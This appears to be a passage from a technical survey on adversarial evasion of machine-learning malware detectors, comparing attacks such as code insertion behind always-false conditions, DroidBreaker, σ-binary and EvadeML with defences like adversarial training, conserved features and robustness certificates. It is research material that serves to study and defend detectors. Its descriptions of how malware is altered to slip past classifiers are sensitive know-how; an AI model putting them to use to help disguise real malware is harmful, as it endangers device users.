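The attack only adds code to the malware. It takes working pieces of code from harmless apps, along with their dependencies, and places them behind a condition that is always false. The new code never runs, but the extractor still finds its features. To estimate the side effects, Pierazzi and colleagues first put each piece into a nearly empty app and extracted that app's features. They discarded any piece whose features looked malicious overall, even if the feature they wanted from it was benign. The attack then selects the most useful pieces for each malware app until the predicted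 score is low enough.

Every altered app that the software managed to build evaded the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues report this as a success rate of 100 percent, leaving out the apps for which their code-insertion tool produced errors. The low-confidence attack stops as soon as the detector outputs "benign", while the high-confidence attack continues until the score is typical of harmless apps. The table shows how often the tool finished without errors:

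| Detector | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research tool, not to any limit on the attack, so it is fair to exclude them when asking whether better software could evade the detector. But if only working objects count, an app that failed to build is a failed attack, and the success rates are those in the table.

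Evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 added features on average, but the apps altered to evade it were similar to those altered to evade DREBIN in size, number of permissions and similar statistics. Most also fell within the normal range for harmless apps. Flipping more bits did not necessarily change the app more, which is a problem for limits on bit flips. Most insertions took less than 100 seconds.

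### Predicting the side effects

Scano and colleagues repeated this experiment for their 2026 paper. They first had to repair the released software, which built only 4 of 100 apps for DREBIN and none for Sec-SVM. After the repair, every attack evaded its detector. The attacks changed an average of 20.7 features for DREBIN and 26.6 for Sec-SVM, compared with predictions of 5.0 and 13.3. The extra changes came from code that the insertion tool imported to satisfy dependencies. The altered apps grew by about 24 percent.

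Their own attack, DroidBreaker, makes smaller edits, and Scano and colleagues argue that the side effects of these are predictable. They record them in a matrix E with one row per feature and one column per edit. An entry is +1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it hides it and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. If t is a list of zeros and ones that marks the edits the attacker makes, the new vector is, in effect,

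x′ = clip(x + E t)

where clip returns any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. The second case matters when two edits hide the same feature, and the first when two edits add it. For a linear detector with weights w, the product wᵀE gives the effect of each edit on the score, side effects included.

Suppose that three edits are available for the malware with features 1 and 3:

| Edit | Features added | Change in score |
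|---|---|---|
| Widget code that reads the device identifier | 5 and 2 | −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 |
| Advertising library that downloads content | 4 and 7 | −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 |
| Camera declaration | 6 | −0.5 |

When side effects are counted along with the intended feature, the camera goes from the worst choice to the best, and the widget goes from the best to useless. Making all three edits lowers the score only from 1.8 to 1.1, so the detector still flags the app. But under the add-only constraint, the vector with features 4, 5 and 6 added scores −1.2 and counts as a successful attack.

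For DREBIN, Scano and colleagues fill in the matrix by matching text strings, which works because the features are strings. They present this as evidence against Pierazzi and colleagues' claim that predicting side effects is generally infeasible. The two positions are compatible. The side effects of small edits may be predictable when the extractor looks for strings, but those of large pieces of code with many dependencies remain hard to predict, as the repeated experiment showed.

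DroidBreaker changed an average of 1.0 feature to evade DREBIN and 6.2 to evade Sec-SVM, the same as an attack that changes only feature vectors. The older attack changed 20.7 and 26.6. DroidBreaker's smaller side effects explain only part of this difference, because it can also hide the malware's features, whereas the older attack can only add features.

### Must an attack survive cleaning and inspection?

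Pierazzi and colleagues object to Grosse and colleagues' manifest additions because preprocessing could remove them. Before classifying the app, a defender could delete permissions that no code uses and components that the manifest declares but the code doesn't contain, which would remove the attacker's additions from the vector. Pierazzi and colleagues also argue that features an attacker can easily fake are usually the first to change when developers improve a detector, so an attack that avoids them is stronger. They therefore added complete pieces of code, and checked that a standard program optimiser did not remove them.

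Scano and colleagues agree that the attacker's edits must be feasible and preserve the malware's behaviour, but they would drop the other two requirements. They reply that no learning-based malware detector does this kind of preprocessing, and that it is harder than it sounds. Programs can call their own code indirectly, so a tool that deletes all code that looks unused may delete code the app needs.

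The argument about difficulty is stronger for code than for the manifest. Deciding whether code can ever run is hard in general, but checking whether a declared component exists in the app is close to a simple lookup. DREBIN's extractor already works out which requested permissions an app uses, because used permissions are one of its eight feature families. DroidBreaker declares components that have no code, so a defender who checked for missing components could undo some of its changes.

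The claim about current detectors is also hard to verify for commercial products. Scano and colleagues support it by citing DREBIN and one other academic design. They also submitted 100 altered apps to about 70 commercial scanners through VirusTotal. On average, 27 percent of the scanners flagged the original apps, 22 percent flagged copies with only a new digital signature, and 13 percent flagged the apps altered by DroidBreaker. Any cleaning these scanners do evidently didn't cancel all the changes. But DroidBreaker hides features as well as adding them, so the result doesn't show that unused additions alone would have survived cleaning.

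Much of this disagreement is about which detector the attacker faces. If a defender adds a cleaning step A, the features become φ(A(z)) instead of φ(z), and an attack on the old detector may fail against the new one. An attack that ignores cleaning can be evidence against a detector that does none, but it is weaker evidence of how that detector would perform after a simple improvement.

Scano and colleagues argue that evading a classifier and deceiving a human analyst are separate goals, and that malware may need to achieve only the first. They also question whether the older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues meets its own standard of plausibility. Pierazzi's team considers its apps plausible by design because nearly all the added code comes from real apps, and it avoids disguising code because that can arouse suspicion. But the always-false conditions in these apps are a form of disguise,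 and nobody has tested whether analysts would notice them.

This reply is convincing when only software examines the app. If a company sends doubtful apps to analysts, the analysts might catch an odd-looking one later, but the classifier has still made a mistake.

### Checking that the altered object still works

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the malware must still work, but researchers check this in very different ways. One way is to use only edits that should not affect behaviour, such as adding code that never runs. If the argument that these edits preserve behaviour is correct, it covers every possible run of the program. Pierazzi and colleagues rely mainly on this argument. They also exclude additions that the user could notice, such as an entry that makes Android offer the malware as an app for opening PDF files.

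The argument assumes that the software makes exactly the intended edits. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator. They call this a "smoke test", a quick check for major damage, and acknowledge that it does not explore every path through an app.

Scano and colleagues compared each altered app's behaviour with the original's. They ran both on a real phone for four minutes, using a program to operate them in the same way. An altered app passed if it had no fatal errors, never ran the added code, and called every monitored system function that the original had called. They monitored functions relevant to security, such as those for storage and networking.

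They applied this test to DroidBreaker, to the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, to ADE, and to AdvDroidZero, a 2023 attack that adds parts of harmless apps without knowing the detector. The table shows how many apps passed at each level:

| Attack | Basic check | No fatal errors | Same monitored functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
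| Pierazzi and colleagues, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

After one repair, the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues produced 100 apps that passed the basic check, but none ran properly. Android rejected faulty code that the insertion tool had imported, and a second repair removed that code. The failure shows that a valid argument that edits are safe is not enough if the software making them has bugs. The apps from the 2020 experiment may still have worked, because Scano and colleagues used a phone with Android 11 and found that the software's stability depended heavily on the versions of several tools.

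After both repairs, 18 of the 50 apps still failed to make some of the original's calls, although the attack had not edited the original code. That count comes from the paper's table, which lists 32 passes; the text gives 38, which would leave 12 failures. Scano and colleagues think the added conditions, which do run, affected how the apps executed. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the differences, and the paper doesn't report how often an unaltered app would fail when compared with itself.

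### Passing a test is weaker than equivalence

Whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer for every pair. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define preserved semantics as agreement on a chosen set of tests, so the strength of a claim that a change preserves semantics depends on those tests.

A four-minute run may never trigger the harmful behaviour. Malware may wait for a certain date or for instructions from a server, and a server from 2018 may no longer respond. If the original app does nothing harmful during the test, the modified app can match it even if the attack has broken the harmful behaviour.

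The comparison also checks which monitored functions an app calls, so it can miss changes in what the app does with them. Suppose the malware sends stolen contacts to a network address, and the attack damages the address while hiding it. The altered app would still call the networking function and could pass, but the contacts would never reach the attacker.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the malware is broken, either. Scano and colleagues traced two of DroidBreaker's four failures to apps that stopped working after being unpacked and rebuilt, even without changes. In the other two, the monitoring tool could not record all the calls. An app might also fail because it no longer loads an advert, even though its harmful part still works.

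Even an imperfect test can change the results considerably. AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN in 84 percent of cases on the 2018 test apps. After Scano and colleagues allowed for apps that no longer worked, the rate fell to an estimated 48 percent. DroidBreaker's rate fell less, from 94 to an estimated 86 percent. Scano and colleagues multiplied each success rate by the attack's average share of working apps, which assumes that the share is the same for every detector. If a detector forces an attack to make more changes, more apps may break, and the true rate against that detector would be lower than the estimate.

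## What a limit on bit flips measures

Every change to a program takes some work and may break it, so an attack that needs only a few bit flips seems more realistic than one that needs hundreds. Partly for this reason, researchers often cap the number of flips or look for the attack that needs the fewest. Critics reply that malware authors need working programs and have no reason to limit the number of flips.

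### Does the size of a change matter to an attacker?

Some evidence suggests that smaller changes are less likely to break an app. In tests by Scano and colleagues, DroidBreaker changed far fewer features than the older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues and left more apps working. However, the two attacks also make different kinds of edits.

Small changes also help attackers get past defences that look for unusual inputs. Li, Cui and colleagues (*PAD*, 2023) tested Android detectors that pair a malware classifier with a second model meant to recognise altered apps. Three of these detectors caught attacks that changed many features, but missed attacks that stopped as soon as the classifier output "benign".

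A cap makes studies easier to compare, too. Without one, a higher success rate may only mean that the attacker could change more.

Limiting changes during training also helps defenders avoid false alarms. Malware with enough harmless features added has nearly the same vector as a harmless program, so a network that learns to flag all such vectors will also flag many harmless programs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) report in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* that an earlier attempt to retrain a PDF detector on adversarial examples made it flag as many as 85 percent of harmless files. This is a good reason to train with a limit, but attackers may still exceed it.

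Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that the size of a change is "insignificant" as long as the malware still works. They contrast malware with a fake bank logo in a spam message, which the attacker can alter only slightly because it has to fool the victim as well as the filter. Victims don't usually inspect malware this way. Most of the apps that Pierazzi and colleagues altered still looked ordinary after gaining many features, which supports this view.

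The number of changes also doesn't reliably indicate the effort involved. Gimenez and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically, while removing an imported function requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have.

The objection is strongest for unused additions, because the hundredth takes hardly more effort than the first. It is weaker for removals, which take more work, but a limit on flips counts additions and removals equally.

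### How σ-binary searches for the fewest flips

The smallest number of flips that evades a detector can still be a useful measure of its stability, provided that the search finds it. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed their attack, σ-binary, for this purpose. It tries to solve

minimise d(x, x + δ) such that the detector labels x + δ benign

where d is the Hamming distance and x + δ must be a binary vector within given bounds for each feature. If the defence has a second model for unusual inputs, the vector must get past that as well.

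Gradient methods can't minimise the Hamming distance directly. A feature that changes by 0.1 counts as one changed position, and so does a feature that changes by 0.9, so the distance has no slope to follow. The first step is therefore to replace it with a smooth approximation:

d̃(x, x + δ) = Σ_j δ_j² / (δ_j² + σ)

Here σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.01, an unchanged feature contributes 0, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.5 and a full flip contributes 0.99. Minimising this sum pushes small changes back towards zero but has little effect on changes close to 1, so the attack concentrates its changes on a few features. The attack divides the sum by the number of features and adds the result to a loss that measures how far the vector is from evading the defence. After each step, it also resets the smallest changes to zero, more aggressively while it is succeeding.

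The result is still a list of fractions, which earlier attacks rounded at 0.5 or at a random threshold drawn for each value. Prioritised binary rounding instead starts from the original vector and flips features one at a time, beginning with the one the search changed most. It checks the detector's output after every flip and stops when the output is "benign".

The seven-feature detector shows the difference. The malware with features 1 and 3 scores 1.8. Suppose the search raises the home-screen widget to 0.9, the advertising library to 0.45 and the camera to 0.2. The score of this fractional vector is

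1.8 − 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.45 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1

which is benign. Rounding at 0.5 keeps only the widget, so the score returns to 0.3 and the attack fails. Random rounding succeeds about half the time. Prioritised rounding adds the widget and then the library, reaches −0.7 and stops after two flips.

The last step, confidence adjustment, changes how far the search must cross the detector's decision boundary. This margin starts small. When the search stops making progress, the attack shifts the margin within a band on either side of the boundary, which produces more candidates near it. Some of these may round to a successful attack with fewer flips. σ-binary keeps the best binary vector it has found.

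### A weak search looks like a robust detector

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested the attack on Malscan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious. They used the 10,000 most common features and assumed the attacker knows everything about the defence. They report 3,104 malicious test apps, which doesn't fit their description of the data, since a fifth of the malware would be only about 2,300 apps.

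The table shows σ-binary's success rate under different flip budgets, the median number of flips in successful attacks, and the share of unaltered harmless apps that each detector flagged. All figures except the medians are percentages.

| Defence | Up to 10 flips | Up to 50 flips | No limit | Median flips | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 3.13 |
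| Training with rFGSM | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 | 6.45 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 | 9.61 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 | 10.43 |

AT-MaxMA trains a network against the strongest of three gradient attacks. PAD-SMA, by Li and colleagues, trains a malware classifier together with a second network that flags unusual vectors. In the version shown here, an app counts as malicious if either network flags it.

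The budget determines which defence looks best. AT-MaxMA is clearly more robust at 10 and 50 flips, but PAD-SMA is slightly more robust with no limit. A study that reported only one of these columns would give a misleading ranking.

The results for PAD-SMA are also much worse than earlier tests had suggested. Li and colleagues reported that, with no limit on flips, it stayed at least 83.45 percent accurate under 27 attacks on Malscan, an attack success rate of at most 16.55 percent. They noted one exception, a mimicry attack that copies features from several harmless apps.

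Most of the gap also appears with older attacks. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests, six older attacks on PAD-SMA had success rates between 37 and 80 percent. Three of the six were versions of projected gradient descent, which Li and colleagues had also used. But Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran the gradient attacks for 10,000 steps and tuned their settings for each defence. Li and colleagues had stopped after 100 steps in their tests of attacks that ignored the second network.

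Rounding made a large difference too. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which minimises Euclidean distance, tends to make many small fractional changes. It evaded the undefended network in 49.45 percent of cases with the better of the two usual rounding methods, and every time with prioritised rounding. Tests using only the usual methods would therefore have made the undefended network appear to resist about half of these attacks.

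An attack can also look weak because it ignores part of the defence. When σ-binary targeted only PAD-SMA's malware classifier, the defence's second network flagged 96.68 percent of the altered vectors, leaving an attack success rate of 3.32 percent. When the attack accounted for both networks, the rate rose to 94.56 percent.

The 2023 figure therefore reflected the weakness of the attacks at least as much as the strength of PAD-SMA. The σ-binary rates are also lower bounds.

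### Few flips do not mean a working attack

σ-binary can change features in both directions. Its rounding step sets a feature to 1 if the search raised its value and to 0 if the search lowered it. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi place bounds on each feature but don't list which ones the attacker may remove. They may have followed Li and colleagues, who allow only additions to the manifest but let the attacker hide some function calls by making them indirectly.

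Even under those rules, a short list of flips may not match any real app. Indirect calls use functions that are also features in this dataset, so hiding one call can clear one bit and set several others. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered only vectors, and their results don't separate additions from removals. The 36.34 percent success rate shows how unstable PAD-SMA's decisions are, but not how much working malware could evade it with 10 flips.

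Searching for the fewest flips may favour attacks that break the malware, because clearing the features that most strongly indicate malware often changes the classifier's score most per flip. In the seven-feature example, both two-flip attacks on the malware with features 1, 2 and 3 clear the SMS permission.

The PDF experiments by Chen and colleagues show this can happen in practice. They used an exact method to find the fewest flips that would evade several monotone classifiers. The method succeeded for all 3,416 malicious test files with at most 15 flips. When they turned the vectors back into PDFs, none of the files was still malicious, because the search had deleted the code that exploits the PDF reader.

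Similarly, a gradient attack got every file past an ordinary neural network with at most 19 flips each, whereas an attack that altered real PDFs and tested each one in a sandbox (an isolated computer for running suspicious files) changed at least 49 features. The second attack did not try to minimise flips, so 49 is not the smallest number possible.

Attacks that keep the malware working can also use few flips. Chen and colleagues evaded one of the monotone classifiers with 1 to 10 flips by moving the malicious code to another place in the file where the PDF reader would still run it. The attacks that had destroyed the malware used about as few flips, so the number of flips could not have distinguished the two kinds of attack.

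### Counting edits instead of bits

One edit to a PDF can flip many bits, so Chen and colleagues count changes to the file's structure. A PDF is organised as a tree whose main branches, or subtrees, hold things such as the pages, the metadata and the actions to perform on opening. Each of their 3,514 binary features records whether a particular path exists in the tree. The subtree distance between two PDFs is the number of subtrees directly below the root in which they differ.

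Changing the metadata subtree can flip up to 4 bits and changing the pages subtree up to 1,195, but each change has a subtree distance of 1. An attacker who inserts a long harmless document into the malware therefore makes a change of distance 1, but could exceed every finite flip budget in the Malscan table.

Chen and colleagues then trained a network to resist every possible change within a small subtree distance. For an insertion, each missing feature in the chosen subtree can take any value from 0 to 1, while existing features stay at 1. The training method calculates a range that contains the network's output for all of these inputs. If every output in that range is classified as malicious, no insertion into that subtree can evade the network. The method handles deletions similarly, except that existing features vary from 0 to 1 and missing features stay at 0.

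The table shows the percentage of malicious test PDFs for which this calculation guaranteed detection, and the percentage of harmless PDFs flagged:

| Training | Any deletion in one subtree | Any insertion in one subtree | Any deletion in two subtrees | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0.07 |
| Deletions and insertions in one subtree | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0.56 |

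The zero for ordinary training reflects a real weakness, not just a failure of the calculation, because a gradient attack that could add features in only one subtree evaded the ordinary network for every file. The robustly trained network has no guarantee against insertions in all 42 subtrees. Another network, trained for this case, detected 99.21 percent of the malware under any such insertion but flagged 1.93 percent of harmless files.

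The guarantees are stricter than a real attack requires, because the calculation includes every combination of features in a subtree, and many of these would produce files that no longer work. Subtree distance is also specific to PDFs, and it counts inserting a page and deleting the malicious code as one change each, though only inserting a page is likely to leave the malware working.

### Pricing changes by cost and gain

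A more general approach is to give each change a price. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the distance limit with a budget ε for the attacker's costs:

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

The cost c can be in money or any other unit that matters to the attacker, and adding a feature can cost more or less than removing it. For binary features, the simplest version adds up the prices of the individual flips:

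c(x, x′) = Σ_{j added} c⁺_j + Σ_{j removed} c⁻_j

If every feature change has weight 1, the total weight is the Hamming distance. An infinite weight forbids a change, so the rules for each feature in earlier sections are also special cases.

Suppose that adding a feature to the malware with features 1 and 3 takes 1 unit of effort, while hiding its network address takes 5. Adding the widget and the advertising library lowers the score to −0.7 and takes 2 units. Hiding the address and adding the widget also takes two flips and gives −0.7, but it takes 6 units. Adding the widget, library and camera takes three flips but only 3 units, half the effort of the two-flip attack that hides the address.

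Kireev and colleagues also consider what the attacker earns. If a successful attack brings a gain g(x′), its profit is

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

and the attacker goes ahead only if the profit is high enough. Someone trying to get a fraudulent payment of $2,000 past a detector can afford to spend more on evasion than someone trying to steal $200, so the two have different budgets. Kireev and colleagues found that a defence that treats every attack as equally important can become less robust against attackers who care about profit. Defences that took the gains into account did well against both kinds of attacker.

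For malware, this approach also justifies rejecting vectors whose programs no longer work, since a broken program earns the attacker nothing. Someone still has to check whether the program works, though, and the attacker's costs are hard to know. Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on these costs, because a detector that resists attackers with low costs also resists those with higher costs. But if the estimates are too low, the defender has to prepare for many changes that no attacker could afford, which may cause more false alarms.

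### Separate limits for additions and removals

Even without exact prices, a researcher can count additions and removals separately. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, do this in a robustness certificate, a guarantee that no change within a given limit will alter a classifier's output. Their limit has two parts:

B(x) = { x′ ∈ {0,1}^m : x′ adds at most r_a features to x and removes at most r_d }

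The certificate uses randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The noise turns each 0 into 1 with probability p₊ and each 1 into 0 with probability p₋.

Suppose the ordinary classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies of x malicious. Some noisy copies of x are identical to noisy copies of an altered vector x′, so the classifier's answers for x limit what it can answer for x′. The certificate finds the worst case over all classifiers h that label the same share p of the copies of x malicious:

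ρ(x, x′) = min_h Pr[h(noisy x′) = malicious]

If ρ is above 0.5 for every x′ in B(x), the smoothed classifier labels them all malicious. Bojchevski and colleagues estimate p from up to a million noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with 99 percent confidence. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

If p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 and an attacker adds one feature, noisy copies of x lack this feature 99 percent of the time and noisy copies of x′ lack it 60 percent. In the worst case, the classifier outputs "malicious" only for copies without the feature, so ρ = p × 0.6 / 0.99, which exceeds 0.5 if p exceeds about 0.825. For one removal, the same calculation shows that p must exceed only about 0.70. If p₊ and p₋ are both 0.1, p must exceed about 0.94 for either change.

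Sparse data need separate probabilities for adding and removing features because they have far more zeros than ones. Flipping each bit of an average DREBIN app with a probability of 1 percent would add about 5,450 features and usually remove none or one of its 48, making the original app almost unrecognisable. With p₊ = 0.0001 and p₋ = 0.6, the noise would add about 55 features and remove about 29.

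Bojchevski and colleagues measured the benefit on a network of scientific papers in which binary features record the words in each paper. The table shows the average number of changes they could certify when the attacker makes only removals or only additions:

| p₊ | p₋ | Removals | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
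| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Separate probabilities help much more with removals than with additions, which is the wrong way round for malware detection, where additions are usually easier for the attacker. If the noise never adds features, a noisy copy of x′ can match one of x only if the noise deletes everything that the attacker added. The condition for certifying r_a additions is then

p · p₋^(r_a) > 0.5

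Grosse and colleagues' attack adds at most 20 features. To certify a detector against that many additions, p₋ would have to be above 0.966, even if the detector labeled every noisy copy malicious. The noise would then leave fewer than two of an average app's 48 features. Noise that also adds features can relax this condition, but on a vector as long as DREBIN's, even a 1 percent chance of adding each absent feature adds thousands of them. Gimenez and colleagues reject certificates for small changes as unrealistic for malware and instead look for detectors that withstand any number of additions.

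## Whether training on feature vectors protects against working attacks

Defenders mostly train on altered feature vectors because altered programs take much longer to produce. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured the difference for Windows malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Projected gradient descent (PGD) took 0.002 seconds to alter a vector. AIMED, an attack that edits the program itself and runs the result to check that it still works, took 45 seconds, more than 20,000 times as long. But the faster method is useful only if the trained detector also resists attackers who need a working program.

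### Impossible vectors and missing ones

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the permitted set S(x) that the researcher defined. A real attacker can reach a different set, S(z), which contains the vectors of working objects. If S(x) leaves out some of these, the detector never trains on them, and a test on S(x) won't show whether it can detect them.

The opposite error, including impossible vectors, can leave a detector vulnerable to real attacks, because min–max training uses only the vectors that its search finds, and these may all be impossible. A detector that resisted every vector in a set containing S(z) would also resist every real attack, but training on only some of those vectors does not guarantee this.

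In the seven-feature detector, training on vectors that break the malware can fail to stop a working attack. Suppose the malware with features 1, 2 and 3 needs the first two to work but can hide its network address (feature 3), and the attacker can add any feature. A training search that ignores these constraints and can flip two bits may clear features 1 and 2, leaving only the address and a score of −0.2. The defender corrects this by raising the weight of feature 3 from 1 to 1.5, so the vector scores 0.3. The real attack hides the address and adds the advertising library and the widget. It still scores −0.2, because the new weight has no effect when feature 3 is missing. The detector also now flags every harmless app that has a suspicious address and none of the other six features.

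A search that keeps features 1 and 2 fixed finds a different vector, with the address hidden and the library, widget and camera added. It scores −0.7, the lowest score the attacker can reach. If the defender then raises the weight of the SMS permission from 2 to 2.8, the scores of all 32 permitted vectors rise by 0.8 and the detector flags all of them.

### Conserved features in PDF files

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, looked for this effect in four PDF detectors. Two describe a file's structure. SL2013 has 6,087 binary features, each recording whether a certain path exists in the file's tree of objects. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with similar meanings, leaving 961 features. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's metadata and content,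 such as its size or how often a keyword occurs. PDFRate-R keeps the numbers, while PDFRate-B replaces each with a bit that is 0 if the number is zero and 1 otherwise.

The real attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, guided by the detector's score, and uses a sandbox to check that the file still behaves maliciously. The feature-space attack looks for a vector x that minimises

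f(x) + λ · Σ_j |x_j − x_{M,j}|²

where f is the malice score and x_M the original malware. For binary features the sum is the Hamming distance. The attack may change any feature in either direction, and a smaller λ makes changes cheaper.

Tong and colleagues attacked each detector, added the successful evasions to the training data, retrained, and repeated this until the attack found nothing new or reached a fixed number of rounds. They then ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. The table shows how many of these 100 files failed to evade each detector:

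| Detector | Original | Retrained on vectors | Retrained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Retraining on feature vectors left a large gap for the two structure-based detectors and none for PDFRate. It could also reduce detection of ordinary malware, as it noticeably did for Hidost when Tong and colleagues held false alarms below 1 percent. The comparison favours the last column because the same attack produced both the training files and the test files.

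PDFRate-B's perfect result before any retraining surprised Tong and colleagues. One likely reason is that EvadeML can raise or lower many of PDFRate's counts but can't easily change them from zero to nonzero or back, so most of PDFRate-B's bits stay the same.

They introduced conserved features to close the gap for the other two detectors. A feature is conserved if changing it alone breaks the malicious function. In SL2013, the path to a script that runs when the file opens is likely to be conserved because it leads to the malicious code. Some ordinary paths, such as the one to the pages, are also likely to be conserved because the script may fail without them. Statistical feature selection misses these paths because harmless files have them too. It tends to pick features that reflect attackers' carelessness, such as a missing author name, which are easy to change.

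Tong and colleagues then repeated the feature-space retraining with the conserved features held fixed. They report that the retraining was then effective even for the structure-based detectors, although it still used only vectors, many of which could be impossible. In the seven-feature example, the search could no longer "succeed" by deleting the SMS permission.

They also tested the hardened detectors against other attacks, including one that imitates harmless files and one that inserts malicious code into them. Detectors retrained on EvadeML's files proved fragile, while those retrained on vectors with conserved features stayed robust against every attack, including those that defeat the conserved features. EvadeML's files are all real, but they come from only one program's search method, and a detector can learn to recognise the patterns that method produces. Realistic training data can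 therefore have the same fault as a permitted set that is too small.

The guarantee covers only features changed "unilaterally". An attacker who moves the malicious code changes several paths at once and may keep the file working, which is how Chen and colleagues evaded a monotone classifier. Their robust training, which covers whole subtrees of a PDF, also carried over to real files. Attacks that evolve altered PDFs needed up to 21 times as many insertions, deletions and similar edits to evade the robustly trained detector as to evade the baseline detectors.

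### Where unrealistic examples helped

PDFs could be a special case, so Dyrmishi and colleagues compared cheap and realistic training examples in three fields. For text, the cheap attack misspells words and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the cheap attack is PGD and the realistic one is FENCE. For Windows malware, they compared PGD with AIMED. The table shows the percentage of the realistic attack's examples that each model classified correctly:

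| Data | No hardening | Hardened on cheap examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on adversarial feature vectors, which take little compute to generate, gave full protection against working attacks for botnets, some for text and practically none for malware. The PGD examples for botnets were useful even though none of them obeyed the rules that tie traffic features together.

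Dyrmishi and colleagues also retrained the malware detector on examples from MoEvA2, the evolutionary attack by Simonetto and colleagues. All of these feature vectors satisfied the listed rules, but the retrained detector's accuracy against AIMED was 75.8 percent, slightly lower than with no hardening. Increasing the number of malware feature vectors from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

To explain this, they compared where the attacks move an example. One measure is the cosine similarity between the changes that two attacks make to the same original, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The other is what they call aggressiveness:

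aggressiveness = d(x, x′) / d(x, x_nn)

Here d is Euclidean distance and x_nn is the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants to imitate. A value of 1 means the attack moved the example as far as that neighbour.

For botnets, the average similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 to 0.97. On the Neris data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. For malware, the similarity to AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED's aggressiveness was 42, compared with about 0.02 for the attacks on feature vectors. AIMED changed hundreds of features that record imported functions, while MoEvA2 changed almost only features that count byte values. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that training on unrealistic examples helps if they change the input in the same direction as realistic ones, by about as much, and through the same features.

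This account is plausible, but the evidence covers only three fields, which also differ in other ways. The botnet detectors are neural networks that trained on new examples throughout, while the malware detector is a random forest retrained once on a fixed set. The unrealistic malware attacks also had a small distance limit, so they may have failed because they stayed too close to the original rather than because they worked on vectors. For text, similarity was about 0.9 and aggressiveness was nearly equal, yet the unrealistic examples gave much less protection than the realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to the misspelled sentences clustering in a smaller region.

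The botnet result is also weaker evidence about working attacks than the table suggests, because FENCE alters only feature vectors, and Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no botnet attack that alters real traffic. Only the text and malware experiments tested training on unrealistic examples against attacks that alter actual text or programs, and in both, it protected less well than training on realistic examples.

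### The same detectors under two kinds of attack

The 2025 competition at the IEEE conference SaTML allows a more direct comparison. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues describe it in *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*. They wanted to test detectors as a first line of defence without the usual simplifying assumptions. The training apps dated from 2017 to 2019. The tests against attackers used 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and a detector qualified only if it flagged at most 1 percent of the harmless ones.

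In the feature-space track, the attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 DREBIN features, and in some families could only add features. The detection rate at the 100-feature limit decided the winner. An evolutionary search started from features of harmless apps and kept the combinations that lowered the detector's score.

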